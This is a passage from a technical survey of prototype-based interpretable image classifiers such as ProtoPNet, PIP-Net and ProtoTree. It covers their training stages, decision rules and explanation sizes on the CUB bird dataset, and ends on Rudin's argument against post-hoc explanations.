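Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, while the weights of the last layer stay fixed. The quantity to minimise is

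cross-entropy + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the second and third costs. Cross-entropy is the usual cost for classification. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the training images. On its own, it would reward any latent space that separates the classes, even one in which no prototype is close to any part of any bird.

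The cluster cost, Clst, deals with that problem. For n training images,

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖²

where the minimum is over all patches z of image i and all prototypes p of its own class. The cost is low if each image has at least one patch close to at least one prototype of its class. The separation cost, Sep, has the same form with the opposite sign, and uses the prototypes of all the other classes:

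Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖²

Suppose a photograph of a sparrow has a smallest squared distance of 0.04 to any prototype of its own species and 0.09 to any prototype of another species. The photograph contributes 0.04 to the sum in the cluster cost and −0.09 to the sum in the separation cost (Sep). Training lowers the total by shrinking the first distance and increasing the second. Without Sep, a prototype might represent something that many species share, such as a plain brown wing or the branch under the bird. Sep penalises such a prototype because images of other species match it closely.

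ProtoPNet keeps a version of the autoencoder network's loss term that draws each image towards a prototype, but drops the network's other distance term. It also has no term that keeps the ten prototypes of a class apart, so several of them may represent the same part. Chen and colleagues report that the three prototypes nearest to one photograph of a Florida jay all show wings, and the three nearest to a photograph of a cardinal all show heads. If two prototypes are almost identical, the same visual evidence adds to the class score twice.

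During this stage, the weight between a prototype and its own class is 1, and the weight between it and every other class is −0.5. Chen and colleagues explain that the negative weight also encourages the network to learn a meaningful latent space. If a patch of a sparrow image comes too close to a woodpecker prototype in that space, the negative weight lowers the image's sparrow score and increases the loss.

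The algebra suggests a more modest role. Let S_k be the sum of the similarities to class k's own prototypes and T the sum over all prototypes. The score of class k is then

S_k − 0.5(T − S_k) = 1.5 S_k − 0.5 T

The term 0.5T is the same for every class, and shifting all scores by the same amount does not change the softmax probabilities. Weights of 1 and −0.5 therefore give the same probabilities as weights of 1.5 and 0. The negative weights make differences between classes count for more during training, but they do not add a separate kind of evidence. Even without them, a woodpecker match would lower the sparrow's probability by raising the woodpecker's score.

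Later researchers often start training with a warm-up. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a procedure that first trains only the prototypes and the extra layers, then trains the rest of the backbone along with them. This lets the new parts adapt before the pretrained features start to change.

### Second training stage: projection onto real patches

After the first stage, a prototype is still a free point in latent space, with no picture attached. Projection replaces it with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its own class:

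p ← the patch z, among all patches of all training images of the class, with the smallest ‖z − p‖

The prototype now has the same values as a latent patch from a known photograph, which a user can look at. ProtoPNet's last training stage changes neither the prototypes nor the backbone, so this match, unlike xDNN's, remains exact in the finished model. The match is between the prototype and the latent patch, however, and a separate calculation produces the rectangle of pixels that the user sees.

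Projection takes about as much computation as passing the training images through an ordinary convolutional layer. The three stages can repeat. Gradient descent then moves the prototypes away from the real patches, and a new projection puts them back on real ones.

Some prototypes show background, such as foliage or sky. Chen and colleagues look for these by finding the training patches closest to each prototype and checking which species they come from. If the patches come from a mixture of species, the prototype usually shows background, and the software can remove it automatically. The patches closest to a prototype of a distinctive head mostly show heads of the same species.

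### How much can projection change the predictions?

Moving 2,000 prototypes changes every similarity score and may change the labels. Chen and colleagues prove that an image the network classified correctly before projection keeps its label if each prototype moves only a small fraction of its distance from the image's closest patch and the correct class outscores the others by enough.

The theorem has a parameter δ between 0 and 1, which controls how far the prototypes may move. If each class has m prototypes, projection can lower the correct class's score by at most Δ and raise any other class's score by at most Δ, where

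Δ = m ln((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

A lead of 2Δ is therefore enough to keep the prediction unchanged. The theorem also assumes that every class has the same number of prototypes, that the weights are 1 within a class and 0 elsewhere, and that the patch closest to each prototype remains the closest after the prototype moves. The assumption about the weights is less restrictive than it looks, because weights of 1 and −0.5 produce the same ranking and make every lead 1.5 times as large.

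For ten prototypes per class, the required lead, 2Δ, is always above 20 ln 2, or about 13.9, and reaches 16.2 when δ is 0.5. It approaches the lower figure only as δ approaches 0 or 1, where the distance that the other classes' prototypes may move shrinks to zero. Those prototypes can move farthest when δ is about 0.44. They may then move by up to a fifth of their distance from the image's closest patch, but the required lead is almost 16.2.

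The red-bellied woodpecker leads the red-cockaded one by 15.85 points. That lead would satisfy the theorem for δ below about 0.30 or above about 0.70, which lets the other classes' prototypes move by at most about 14% of that distance. The comparison is rough, because the published totals come from a finished network with weights slightly above 1, and a third species may have scored higher than the red-cockaded woodpecker. Still, even a photograph that the network labels with odds of millions to one only just meets the condition. The guarantee doesn't cover photographs with close scores, whose labels are the most likely to change.

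The same assumptions in fact justify a guarantee twice as strong. They allow the squared distance to a prototype of the correct class to grow by a factor of at most 1 + δ, which lowers its similarity by at most ln(1 + δ). For a prototype of another class, the squared distance can shrink by a factor of at most about 2 − δ, which raises the similarity by at most ln(2 − δ). Over ten prototypes in each class, the lead therefore shrinks by at most

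10 ln(1 + δ) + 10 ln(2 − δ) = Δ

So a lead of Δ, which is between 6.9 and 8.1 points, is enough. The woodpecker photograph's lead is well above that.

The limit on movement is harder to satisfy. Chen and colleagues say that minimising the cluster cost ensures small moves, but that cost only gives every image a nearby prototype, which doesn't guarantee that every prototype has a nearby patch. If a prototype is never the closest one for any image, the cluster cost doesn't pull on it, and projection may move it far.

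A prototype also exceeds the limit for the image that supplies it, unless it already matched that image's patch. It moves the full distance to the patch, while the theorem allows a prototype of the correct class to move at most 41% of that distance. The move is harmless here because it raises the similarity to its maximum, but it shows how narrow the theorem's conditions are.

*ProtoSolo* (2025), which proposes a network without projection, reports that ProtoPNet classified 79.2% of images correctly with projection and 79.8% without it. The difference is small, but projection could have changed the labels of more than 0.6% of images, since images that became correct would offset others that became wrong.

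### Third training stage: a sparse last layer

The last stage leaves the backbone and the prototypes alone and adjusts only the weights of the final layer. For CUB there are 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 of them. Just 2,000 link a prototype to its own class, and the other 398,000 link it to a different one. Training minimises

cross-entropy + λ Σ |w_kj|

where the sum covers only the links between a prototype and a different class. A penalty on absolute values tends to push weights all the way to zero, unlike a penalty on squares, which merely makes them small. Because the similarity scores no longer change, the problem is convex: it has no poor local minimum in which training could get stuck.

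This stage is meant to discourage negative evidence. With weights of −0.5, the model would classify a bird as a sparrow partly because the photograph contains nothing like the 1,990 prototypes of other species, such as a woodpecker's head or an albatross's beak. Such reasoning may be sound, but few people would read an explanation that long. With those weights near zero, a class's score depends almost entirely on its own ten prototypes, and the explanation fits on one page. Chen and colleagues add that this stage further improves accuracy.

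Weights near zero can still add up to a large effect. Soria and colleagues (2026) observe that traditional ProtoPNets have dense final layers, in which every prototype slightly influences every class. If 1,990 prototypes each had a similarity of 1 and a weight of −0.01, together they would lower a class's score by 19.9 points, more than the woodpecker's lead. Much of this would cancel out between classes with similar weights, but a sheet that lists only a class's own prototypes would not show how much remained.

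### Drawing a prototype

Projection identifies the photograph and the cell of the grid from which a prototype comes. To show it to a user, the software has to select some pixels. Chen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They pass the source photograph through the trained network and take the prototype's 7 by 7 activation map.
2. They enlarge the map to 224 by 224, the size of the photograph, with smooth transitions between the cells.
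3. They find the 95th percentile of the enlarged map, the value that only 5% of its pixels exceed.
4. They draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above that value, and crop the photograph to it.

A similar rectangle on the new photograph marks the region that matches the prototype. The user sees the two crops side by side, usually along with the full source photograph and the enlarged map, displayed as a heat map.

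The rectangle encloses every pixel above the 95th percentile, so it covers at least 5 percent of the image. That is about 2,500 pixels, or a 50 by 50 square, which is more than twice the area of one cell. This minimum is the same for a prototype of an eye and a prototype of a whole wing. If the strongest pixels lie in two separate places, the rectangle also includes everything between them. Its contents may not have determined the similarity score, because a cell's numbers depend on more of the photograph than its own square.

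People also supply the names of the parts, such as "head" or "wing", when they look at the crops; the network stores no such labels. Chen and colleagues support these names by collecting the patches nearest to a prototype from all the training and test images. For one prototype, these are all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. A third matches the feet of gulls. They say the nearest patches are generally this consistent, but they show only three prototypes and give no count for the rest.

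### Summed evidence and the single best match

ProtoPNet and xDNN both show stored examples. In ProtoPNet, each of a class's prototypes found in the photograph adds points to that class's score, whereas in xDNN an image needs to resemble only one of the class's prototypes.

The two rules can give different predictions from the same similarity scores. Suppose class A has one prototype with a score of 6 and nine with 0.5, while all ten of class B's prototypes score 1.5. If every weight is 1, the totals are 10.5 for A and 15 for B, so ProtoPNet's rule predicts B. Angelov and Soares's rule would predict A because A has the best single match. A is probably right if that match is a marking that no other species has, but the sum gives the better answer if the match is an accidental resemblance in the background.

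Summing the scores makes a label depend less on any one comparison. If a branch hid the woodpecker's wing, the bird's class would lose at most the 4.95 points from that prototype and would still lead its rival by about 10.9, if the other scores stayed the same. With ε at 0.0001, a misleading prototype can add at most 9.21 times its weight, whereas in xDNN one mislabelled picture can decide a label. But summing requires some balance between the classes, because a class with more prototypes has more chances to gain points. Partly for this reason, ProtoPNet starts with the same number of prototypes for each class, and after pruning, new weights in the last layer can compensate for any difference.

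The price of summing is a longer explanation. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, demonstrate this with an imaginary network that has five prototypes and two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first photo | Similarity, second photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
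| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first photograph gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal. If the explanation showed only the best match, it would be that the bird has a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8. The second photograph would get the same explanation, but it gets 137 points for emperor and 115 for royal. The best match alone therefore doesn't account for the label, even though it is part of the calculation.

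Soria and colleagues ask how many similarity scores an explanation must contain to guarantee the label. They reveal the scores from the highest down and let each hidden score take any value from zero to the lowest one revealed. They stop when no combination of hidden scores could change the label. For the first penguin, the 8 and the 3 are enough, because even the hidden scores least favourable to royal give it 95 points against 81 for emperor.

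A real ProtoPNet needs far more scores for the guarantee. On CUB, Soria and colleagues found that it took an average of 239 out of 2,000, with 217 for correctly labelled images and 352 for the others. They concluded that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations, which show a fixed number of top matches, are misleading or too optimistic. When they repeated the test in 2026 with another trained network, the average was 314, and the number varied widely from image to image. Under xDNN's rule, by contrast, the highest score is always enough if the prototypes share a common scale.

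The figures of 239 and 314 reflect a strict standard, because the guarantee has to hold for every conceivable combination of hidden scores. Many of those combinations would never occur in a photograph of a bird. For example, hundreds of prototypes from an unrelated species would never all match almost as well as the best ones shown. The 2026 experiments also used unpruned networks, and pruning would lower the counts. A user may need far fewer comparisons to get a fair idea of why a typical photograph received its label, but the ten highest scores will seldom be enough to guarantee that label.

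## How have later networks changed the prototypes and the decision rule?

A ProtoPNet explanation can show ten prototypes, which seldom guarantee the label, or all 2,000, which are too many to read. Later networks are meant to make the full calculation shorter or easier to follow. Some let classes share prototypes, some remove most of the weights, and some replace the weighted sum with a different rule. Several networks from 2026 address a separate problem, which is that many of a class's prototypes show the same part of the bird.

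Researchers usually compare these models by explanation size, the number of prototypes a reader must look at. They may count the prototypes that support the predicted class, those that affect any class's score for one photograph, or those in the whole model. For ProtoPNet on CUB, these counts are 10, 2,000 and 2,000. The first count leaves out the prototypes of other classes, although the label depends on those classes' scores too. Some published comparisons use different counts for different models, which makes one model look far more compact than another when it isn't.

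### Sharing prototypes between classes

Many bird species have yellow bellies, and ProtoPNet needs a separate yellow-belly prototype for each. ProtoPShare starts with a trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes that have similar meanings, which leaves 400 prototypes for CUB. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* that this lengthens training, because merging can begin only after ProtoPNet is fully trained.

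Their own model, ProtoPool, learns the sharing during training. It has a pool of 202 prototypes for the 200 species, and each species fills up to ten slots from the pool. A slot holds one probability qᵢ for each prototype i. Its similarity to a photograph is

g_slot = Σᵢ qᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the photograph's similarity to prototype i. At first every qᵢ is about 0.005, so the slot averages the entire pool. A technique called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the numbers behind these probabilities and gradually sharpens them, until one prototype has a probability close to 1. This lets gradient descent adjust the choice of prototypes along with everything else. An extra cost discourages a species from choosing the same prototype twice. In the finished model, each probability above 0.5 becomes 1 and the rest become 0, and the class score is again a weighted sum, now over the slots.

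In one example, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes of yellow feathers, and each has three more of its own for its head and wings. Unlike ProtoPNet's separate lists, such overlaps show which species the model treats as alike and in what respect.

ProtoPool cuts the number of prototypes by a factor of ten, to 202, but hardly changes the number of links between prototypes and species. Each of the 200 species has ten slots, so there are up to 2,000 links, and the average prototype is shared by about ten species. Understanding the whole model requires knowing those links as well as the prototypes.

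ProtoPool also changes the similarity score. ProtoPNet takes the highest similarity among the patches of a photograph, so a prototype of blue sky can score as well as a prototype of a beak. Rymarczyk and colleagues subtract the average:

gᵢ = highest patch similarity − average patch similarity

Focal similarity is a prototype's highest score across an image's patches minus its average score. Suppose a sky prototype scores 5 in 40 of the 49 patches and 0 in the rest. Its average is 4.08, so its focal similarity is only 0.92. A beak prototype that scores 5 in two patches and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.20 and a focal similarity of 4.80. The formula favours small, distinctive features, but the best-matching patch alone no longer determines the score. If a warbler fills the frame, its yellow feathers match in many patches, and the yellow-feather prototype scores lower than it would for a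 more distant bird. The user can't see the reason for the lower score by comparing crops of the prototype and its best-matching patch.

### Short scoring sheets

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net*, keep the idea of a scoring sheet and try to make most of its entries zero. Their network has no separate list of prototypes and measures no distances. Instead, each output channel of the backbone acts as a prototype. At every location in the picture, a softmax turns the channel values into shares that add up to 1, so a patch can belong fully to only one prototype. The rest of the calculation is short:

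presence of prototype d = its highest share at any location

score of class k = Σ_d presence_d × w_dk, with every w_dk ≥ 0

The user sees the training patches in which a channel is most active. These patches illustrate the prototype, whereas a ProtoPNet prototype has exactly the same latent values as one patch of a photograph.

The network first trains without class labels. It receives two altered versions of each photograph, for instance with different colours, and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. It could do this by assigning every patch to a single prototype, so an additional loss term requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images. The network learns the class weights only after this stage.

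To get short explanations, Nauta and colleagues had to deal with a side effect of the usual training cost. With scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, a softmax already gives the second class a probability of 98.3%. The network then has little reason to lower the other two scores, and irrelevant prototypes keep their small positive weights. During training, PIP-Net therefore passes each class score s through

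ln(s² + 1)

before the softmax. Raising the correct class's score from 6 to 7 now gains only 0.30, while lowering a rival's from 2 to 1 gains 0.92. Training thus has a stronger incentive to cut unneeded weights than to enlarge those that already work. The finished model uses the plain sum.

With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, as its backbone, PIP-Net used 495 of the 768 available prototypes on CUB. Of the 153,600 possible weights between prototypes and species, 99.3% were zero, leaving about five nonzero weights per species. For a single photograph, an average of ten prototypes counted towards at least one class, and four counted towards the predicted class.

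These averages leave out prototypes with a presence of 0.1 or less. A prototype with a presence of 0.09 and a weight of 10 still adds 0.9 points, which could decide a close case. The same comparison counts 2,000 prototypes for a ProtoPNet prediction, including those that barely match. PIP-Net's explanations are much shorter, but the ratio of 200 to 1 overstates the difference.

Non-negative weights also let the model abstain. If a photograph contains none of the relevant prototypes, all the scores are close to zero, which the user can read as "none of the above". ProtoPNet's softmax, by contrast, always distributes 100% of the probability among the known classes. To test abstention, Nauta and colleagues set a threshold for each class so that the bird model accepted 95% of bird photographs. With these thresholds, it wrongly accepted 8.1% of cat and dog photographs and 1.1% of car photographs.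 An unfamiliar species of bird would be a harder test, since it shares many parts with the known ones.

### One match per class

*ProtoSolo* shortens the explanation further by letting only one prototype speak for each class. The model still stores ten prototypes per class, but it discards all except the best match:

G_k = highest similarity to any prototype of class k

score of class k ≈ w_k G_k

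The second line is approximate because the last layer also has weights between different classes, but training pushes all of these below 0.005. xDNN likewise picks the best match in each class and then the best class. The two rules differ in the learned weight w_k, which can change which class wins. In one printed example, a photograph has a similarity of 4.99 to a Laysan albatross prototype and gets 15.89 points for that class, so the weight is about 3.18. For the western gull, the similarity is 1.92 and the score is 5.11, so the weight is about 2.66. If the gull's similarity rose to 5.5, it would be the better match but would earn only 14.6 points, and the label would remain albatross, so the explanation has to include the weights as well as the similarities.

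ProtoSolo's prototypes also differ from ProtoPNet's. The backbone produces 64 feature maps, each a 7-by-7 grid of cells that records where one kind of pattern occurs. A ProtoPNet prototype describes a single cell across all the maps, while a ProtoSolo prototype is one entire map. An entire map covers the whole image, which helps when the decision depends on a single comparison. But the network compares maps cell by cell, so the score depends on where the pattern appears in the image. Cropping the photographs to the bird reduces this problem but does not remove it.

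The similarity formula can also match a prototype to a map that records a different kind of pattern, because it searches all 64 maps for the best match. For example, a map of red areas could match a prototype from a map of stripes if the two have a similar layout. The user would see two highlighted regions of similar shape and might assume that the model had found the same feature in both.

*ProtoSolo* reports an explanation size of 1 for its own model, 10 for ProtoPNet and 202 for ProtoPool, but the first two are prototype counts for one class and the third is for the whole model. ProtoPool needs at most ten prototypes per class, and ProtoSolo has 2,000 in total, as many as ProtoPNet. To check one label against every rival, a reader would need 200 comparisons, one per species.

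### A path instead of a sum

Even a short scoring sheet requires the reader to weigh several numbers against each other. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaces the sum with a series of questions, as in the board game "Guess Who?". Its model, ProtoTree, is a binary tree with one part prototype at each branching point. A photograph goes right if it contains the part and left if it doesn't. One path shown in the paper identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

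A strict yes or no would prevent gradient descent from working, because a small change in a prototype would usually change nothing. During training, each photograph therefore goes both ways, with probabilities that depend on the distance d between the prototype and the nearest patch:

probability of going right = exp(−d)

probability of reaching a leaf = product of the probabilities along its path

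prediction = Σ over leaves (probability of the leaf × class probabilities in the leaf)

Suppose the distances at three successive branching points are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5. The photograph goes right with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.82 at the first two and left with probability 0.78 at the third. It reaches the leaf at the end of this path with probability 0.58, and the other leaves share the remaining 0.42. At this stage, every leaf contributes to every prediction, so the explanation has to cover the whole tree.

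After training, Nauta and colleagues turn the soft tree into a hard one. The simpler method takes one branch at a time:

```
start at the top of the tree
while the current point has a prototype:
    d = distance from the prototype to the nearest patch
    if exp(-d) > 0.5, go right; otherwise go left
return the class of the leaf
```

The step-by-step method's cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 0.69. The other method computes the probabilities of all the leaves and picks the most probable one. The two methods can pick different leaves. If a photograph goes right with probability 0.55 and then faces an even split, each leaf on that side has a probability of 0.275. A leaf on the left, reached with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.9, has a probability of 0.405, but the step-by-step method never reaches it because it goes right at the first split.

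On CUB, the step-by-step method gave the same label as the soft tree for 98.7% of test images, and the most-probable-leaf method did so for 99.9%. Accuracy hardly changed with either. But the step-by-step method is better for explanation, because the path it shows is the entire calculation after the backbone. The most-probable-leaf method chooses its path by comparing all of them, and the user doesn't see that comparison.

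A tree of height 9 starts with 511 prototypes and 512 leaves. After training, most leaves have either one clear class or nearly equal probabilities for all classes. Nauta and colleagues remove the leaves with nearly equal probabilities, which leaves about 202 prototypes. A prediction then takes from three to nine tests, with an average of 8.3. This is close to the best any such tree could do, since telling 200 equally common species apart takes at least 7.6 yes-or-no questions on average. Combining five trees raises the maximum to 45 tests per prediction and the total to 1,008 prototypes.

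Using so few prototypes makes it harder for a tree to handle variation within a species. A tree with 202 prototypes has 203 leaves, barely more than one per species, so nearly all birds of a species have to follow the same path. If the path for scarlet tanagers begins by checking for a red chest, the female, which is olive-yellow, will end up at a different leaf. ProtoPNet can learn separate prototypes for the males and females of a species and add up the scores of whichever ones match.

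Hidden parts cause a similar problem. If a branch covers a bird's wing, the tree finds no match, just as it would for a bird without that kind of wing, and in a hard tree later evidence can't outweigh one wrong turn. In ProtoPNet, a missing match only lowers the class's score.

Rymarczyk and colleagues object to explanations that consist mainly of absences. A tree could label a bird a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, but many other species lack them too. They are right that such an explanation teaches the user little, although the same answers may be enough to separate the sparrow from the other 199 species in the dataset.

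Each prototype near the top of the tree has to split a large, mixed group of species with a single image patch, and Nauta and colleagues found that these prototypes were sometimes less clear than the ones near the leaves. This is a problem for readers because the top prototype appears in every explanation. Some tests also use the background. The path printed for a white-breasted nuthatch includes a patch of sky, and a green leaf helps to separate the grey catbird from the black tern. Such shortcuts are at least easy to find, because each has a definite place on the path.

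### Evidence from presence and absence

ProtoTree uses absence as evidence, but only in a fixed sequence of tests. Classification by components, a method from 2019, combines presence and absence in one score. Its components are patterns that belong to no particular class. For each class, a component may have to be present, may have to be absent, or may not matter. Let R_k be the probability that component k has to be present, N_k the probability that it has to be absent, and d_k the probability that the model detects it in the photograph. If all components are equally likely to appear, the class probability is

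p = Σ_k [R_k d_k + N_k (1 − d_k)] / Σ_k (R_k + N_k)

*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024), whose writers include the lead author of the original method, shows that this formula can contradict the model's explanation. Suppose a class has two components, one with R = 0.9 and one with N = 0.9. The model detects the first with certainty and the second not at all, so p = 1.8/1.8 = 1. If both values were 0.001 instead, the explanation would describe each component as 99.9% irrelevant to the class, but the model would still be certain, because p = 0.002/0.002 = 1. The flaw also hampers training, because many poor settings produce a perfect score.

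Their revision removes the option "does not matter" and gives each class a fixed budget of importance to divide among the components:

p = Σ_k b_k [r_k d_k + (1 − r_k)(1 − d_k)], with Σ_k b_k = 1

Here r_k is the probability that the class requires component k, and b_k is that component's share of the budget. An irrelevant component gets a share of zero. The class probability can reach 1 only if every component with a nonzero share is present or absent exactly as required.

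Saralajew and colleagues illustrate the rule with the vermilion flycatcher, which resembles a cardinal but has a pointed beak instead of a broad one. Suppose the flycatcher class gives a weight of 0.6 to the presence of a pointed beak and 0.4 to the absence of a broad one. If the model detects the pointed beak with probability 0.9 and the broad one with probability 0.1, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9.

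The same score can be written as 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4. In this form, the broad beak has a negative weight and the class has a constant bonus of 0.4. So evidence from absence has much the same algebra as the negative weights that ProtoPNet tries to remove. The revision adds a fixed scale, on which every score lies between 0 and 1 and a share of 0.4 means the same in every class.

PIP-Net has no such scale. In a PIP-Net that Saralajew and colleagues examined, the average weight was 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay, so equally strong matches added about 60% more to the blue jay's score. They also show a fish crow that PIP-Net labelled a common raven. The component most similar to the photograph, a patch of feathers, was correct evidence for the crow, but a less similar component, a hooked beak, counted for more because it had a higher weight. A user who looked only at the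 similarities would have expected PIP-Net to choose the crow.

When Saralajew and colleagues kept the fixed budget but removed negative evidence, which comes from the absence of a prototype, accuracy on CUB fell from 87.8% to 28.6%. This suggests that, at least under this rule, a model can't simply drop negative evidence to suit its readers. A prototype that matches can be shown next to the matching part of the photograph, but to check that a prototype is absent, the reader must search the whole picture. The network has up to 768 components, the number of channels in its backbone, and any of them may provide positive or negative evidence.

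### Prototypes that duplicate one another

A short list of prototypes is informative only if the prototypes show different things. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) prints the ten prototypes of one ProtoPNet class, six of which show nearly identical wing patterns. Researchers call this prototype collapse, and it means the same wing can add to the class score six times.

In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute prototype collapse to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Late in training, cross-entropy tends to draw the features of each class towards a single average, an effect known as neural collapse. Prototypes that have to stay close to those features then converge on the same point. Earlier networks added a penalty for similar prototypes, but a strong enough pull from the classification loss can override it.

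Their model, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), uses a strict constraint instead. The prototypes of a class are directions u₁, ..., u_K in latent space, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. Mathematicians call the set of all such arrangements a Stiefel manifold. After every training step, the algorithm restores the right angles, so two prototypes can never coincide. For patches z of the photograph, the class score is

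score = Σ_k σ_k × max over patches (u_k · z)²

where σ_k ≥ 0 is the importance of direction k. Each training step also subtracts a small fixed amount from every σ_k and sets negative results to zero, which switches off directions that contribute little. AMP starts with ten per class. For most CUB photographs three remain active, and for photographs of cars usually four.

Because of the square in this formula, a patch pointing in exactly the opposite direction to u_k scores as high as one pointing the same way. Two patches can therefore count as equal evidence even though they have opposite values on that feature.

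Keeping directions at right angles in latent space also doesn't guarantee that they respond to different parts of the bird. In the extreme case that Jia and colleagues describe, all patches of a class have the same features, so each direction would respond equally everywhere. AMP therefore adds two further loss terms, which concentrate each direction's response in a small area and penalise overlap between areas. Removing the right-angle constraint lowered accuracy on CUB by 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 and 0.3 for removing these two terms. So the constraint helps, but these results don't show that it would prevent collapse by itself.

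A more direct test comes from Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*. OPAL doesn't learn its prototypes at all. It reserves five output channels for each class, 1,000 for CUB, and treats each channel as a fixed axis at right angles to all the others. The backbone learns to produce features that fit these axes. As in PIP-Net, a softmax makes the channels compete at every location, and the model keeps each channel's highest share, s_k. Carretero and colleagues define the decision as the smallest distance to a fixed point for each class. Because all the distances involve the same scaling, this reduces to a simple rule:

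label = the class whose five channels have the largest sum s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅

There are no learned class weights to read. The rule also encourages a class to use all five channels. Five shares of 0.4 have about the same overall strength, measured by the sum of squares, as a single share of 0.89, but they add up to 2.0 instead of 0.89.

To measure collapse, Carretero and colleagues checked whether the five channels of a class peaked in different cells of the grid. The score is 0% if all five cells differ and 100% if all five coincide. With the softmax, it was between 0.1% and 4.9% on five datasets. Without the softmax, it was between 72.1% and 93.6%, even though the axes were still orthogonal. On CUB, the five channels then peaked in fewer than two different cells on average. In this design, competition for locations prevented the collapse, while orthogonality alone did not. The measure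 is lenient because two neighbouring cells on the same wing count as different.

Lin and Wright separate the prototypes by another route. Their network, DAPL, has ten attention heads, components that each combine information from across the picture in their own way. The first prototype of every class sees only the output of the first head, the second prototype only that of the second, and so on:

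score of class c = Σ_h w_ch × similarity(output of head h, prototype h of class c)

The heads often specialise, but this formula doesn't force them to, so Lin and Wright add a loss term that pushes the prototypes of different heads apart. They score diversity from 0 to 1, deducting points for prototypes that overlap on one body part or cluster on a few parts. ProtoPNet scored 0.152 and DAPL 0.277. DAPL's score rose to 0.427 when training also penalised matches outside the bird's outline. Much of the improvement therefore came from extra information about the bird's location, which the other networks did not have. DAPL still has 2,000 prototypes, so its explanations are more varied than ProtoPNet's but no shorter.

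### The cost of training

Many of these changes make training more complicated. ProtoPShare adds a fourth stage to ProtoPNet's three. PIP-Net needs ten passes through the data to train its prototypes and then 60 to train the whole model, with three loss terms to balance.

ProtoTree is simpler to train. It needs only the classification loss and one projection at the end, because its prototypes already lie within about 0.002 of a real patch on average. OPAL is simpler still, with a single stage of 30 passes, one loss and no projection. This is partly because it gives up the stored examples that prototype classifiers are named after. It uses fixed axes instead, and displays the patches where a channel responded most strongly.

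xDNN avoids the problem because its backbone stays frozen, but its features therefore cannot adapt to the task. If the backbone gives two species of sparrow almost the same features, no choice of prototypes will separate them. Carretero and colleagues make the same point about methods that add prototypes to a finished classifier: the quality of the prototypes can be no better than the features the network has already learned. The approach therefore depends heavily on the pretrained network, and a stronger backbone can improve both the labels and the comparisons without any change to the decision rule.

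### Explanation sizes on CUB

The table lists the three counts separately. The figures for ProtoPShare, ProtoTree and PIP-Net come from Nauta and colleagues' PIP-Net paper, and most of the others can be calculated from the number of prototypes per class. The totals for AMP assume three active prototypes for every species.

| Model | Decision rule | For the predicted class | For all classes, one photograph | Whole model |
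|---|---|---|---|---|
| xDNN | best single match | 1 | 200 (one per class) | grows with the data |
| ProtoPNet | weighted sum | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| ProtoPShare | weighted sum, merged prototypes | – | 400 | 400 |
| ProtoPool | weighted sum over slots | up to 10 | 202 | 202 |
| PIP-Net | sum with few, non-negative weights | 4 | 10 | 495 |
| ProtoSolo | best match in each class × weight | 1 | 200 (one per class) | 2,000 |
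| ProtoTree | path of yes-or-no tests | 8.3 (at most 9) | 8.3 (at most 9) | 202 |
| Classification by components, revised | agreement with required presence and absence | up to 768 | up to 768 | up to 768 |
| AMP | weighted sum over directions at right angles | about 3 | about 600 | about 600 |
| OPAL | sum of five competing channels | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DAPL | weighted sum, one prototype per attention head | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

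## Why are these models called inherently interpretable, and does the argument hold?

A short explanation is worth reading only if it accurately describes the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the explanations given by networks such as ProtoPNet are accurate by construction and that post-hoc explanations cannot be. Rudin gives no single definition of "interpretable", but an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with expert knowledge of the subject. Models can be interpretable to different degrees. ProtoPNet restricts every class score to a weighted sum of similarities to patches of training photographs.

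### Rudin's argument

The argument starts with the fidelity of post-hoc explanations, which Rudin defines as second models that imitate most of a black box's behaviour. A perfect imitation could replace the black box, so an imitation that people use alongside it must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust the explanation.

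Even an imitation that matches a model's outputs may rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS depends on race only through these correlations. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

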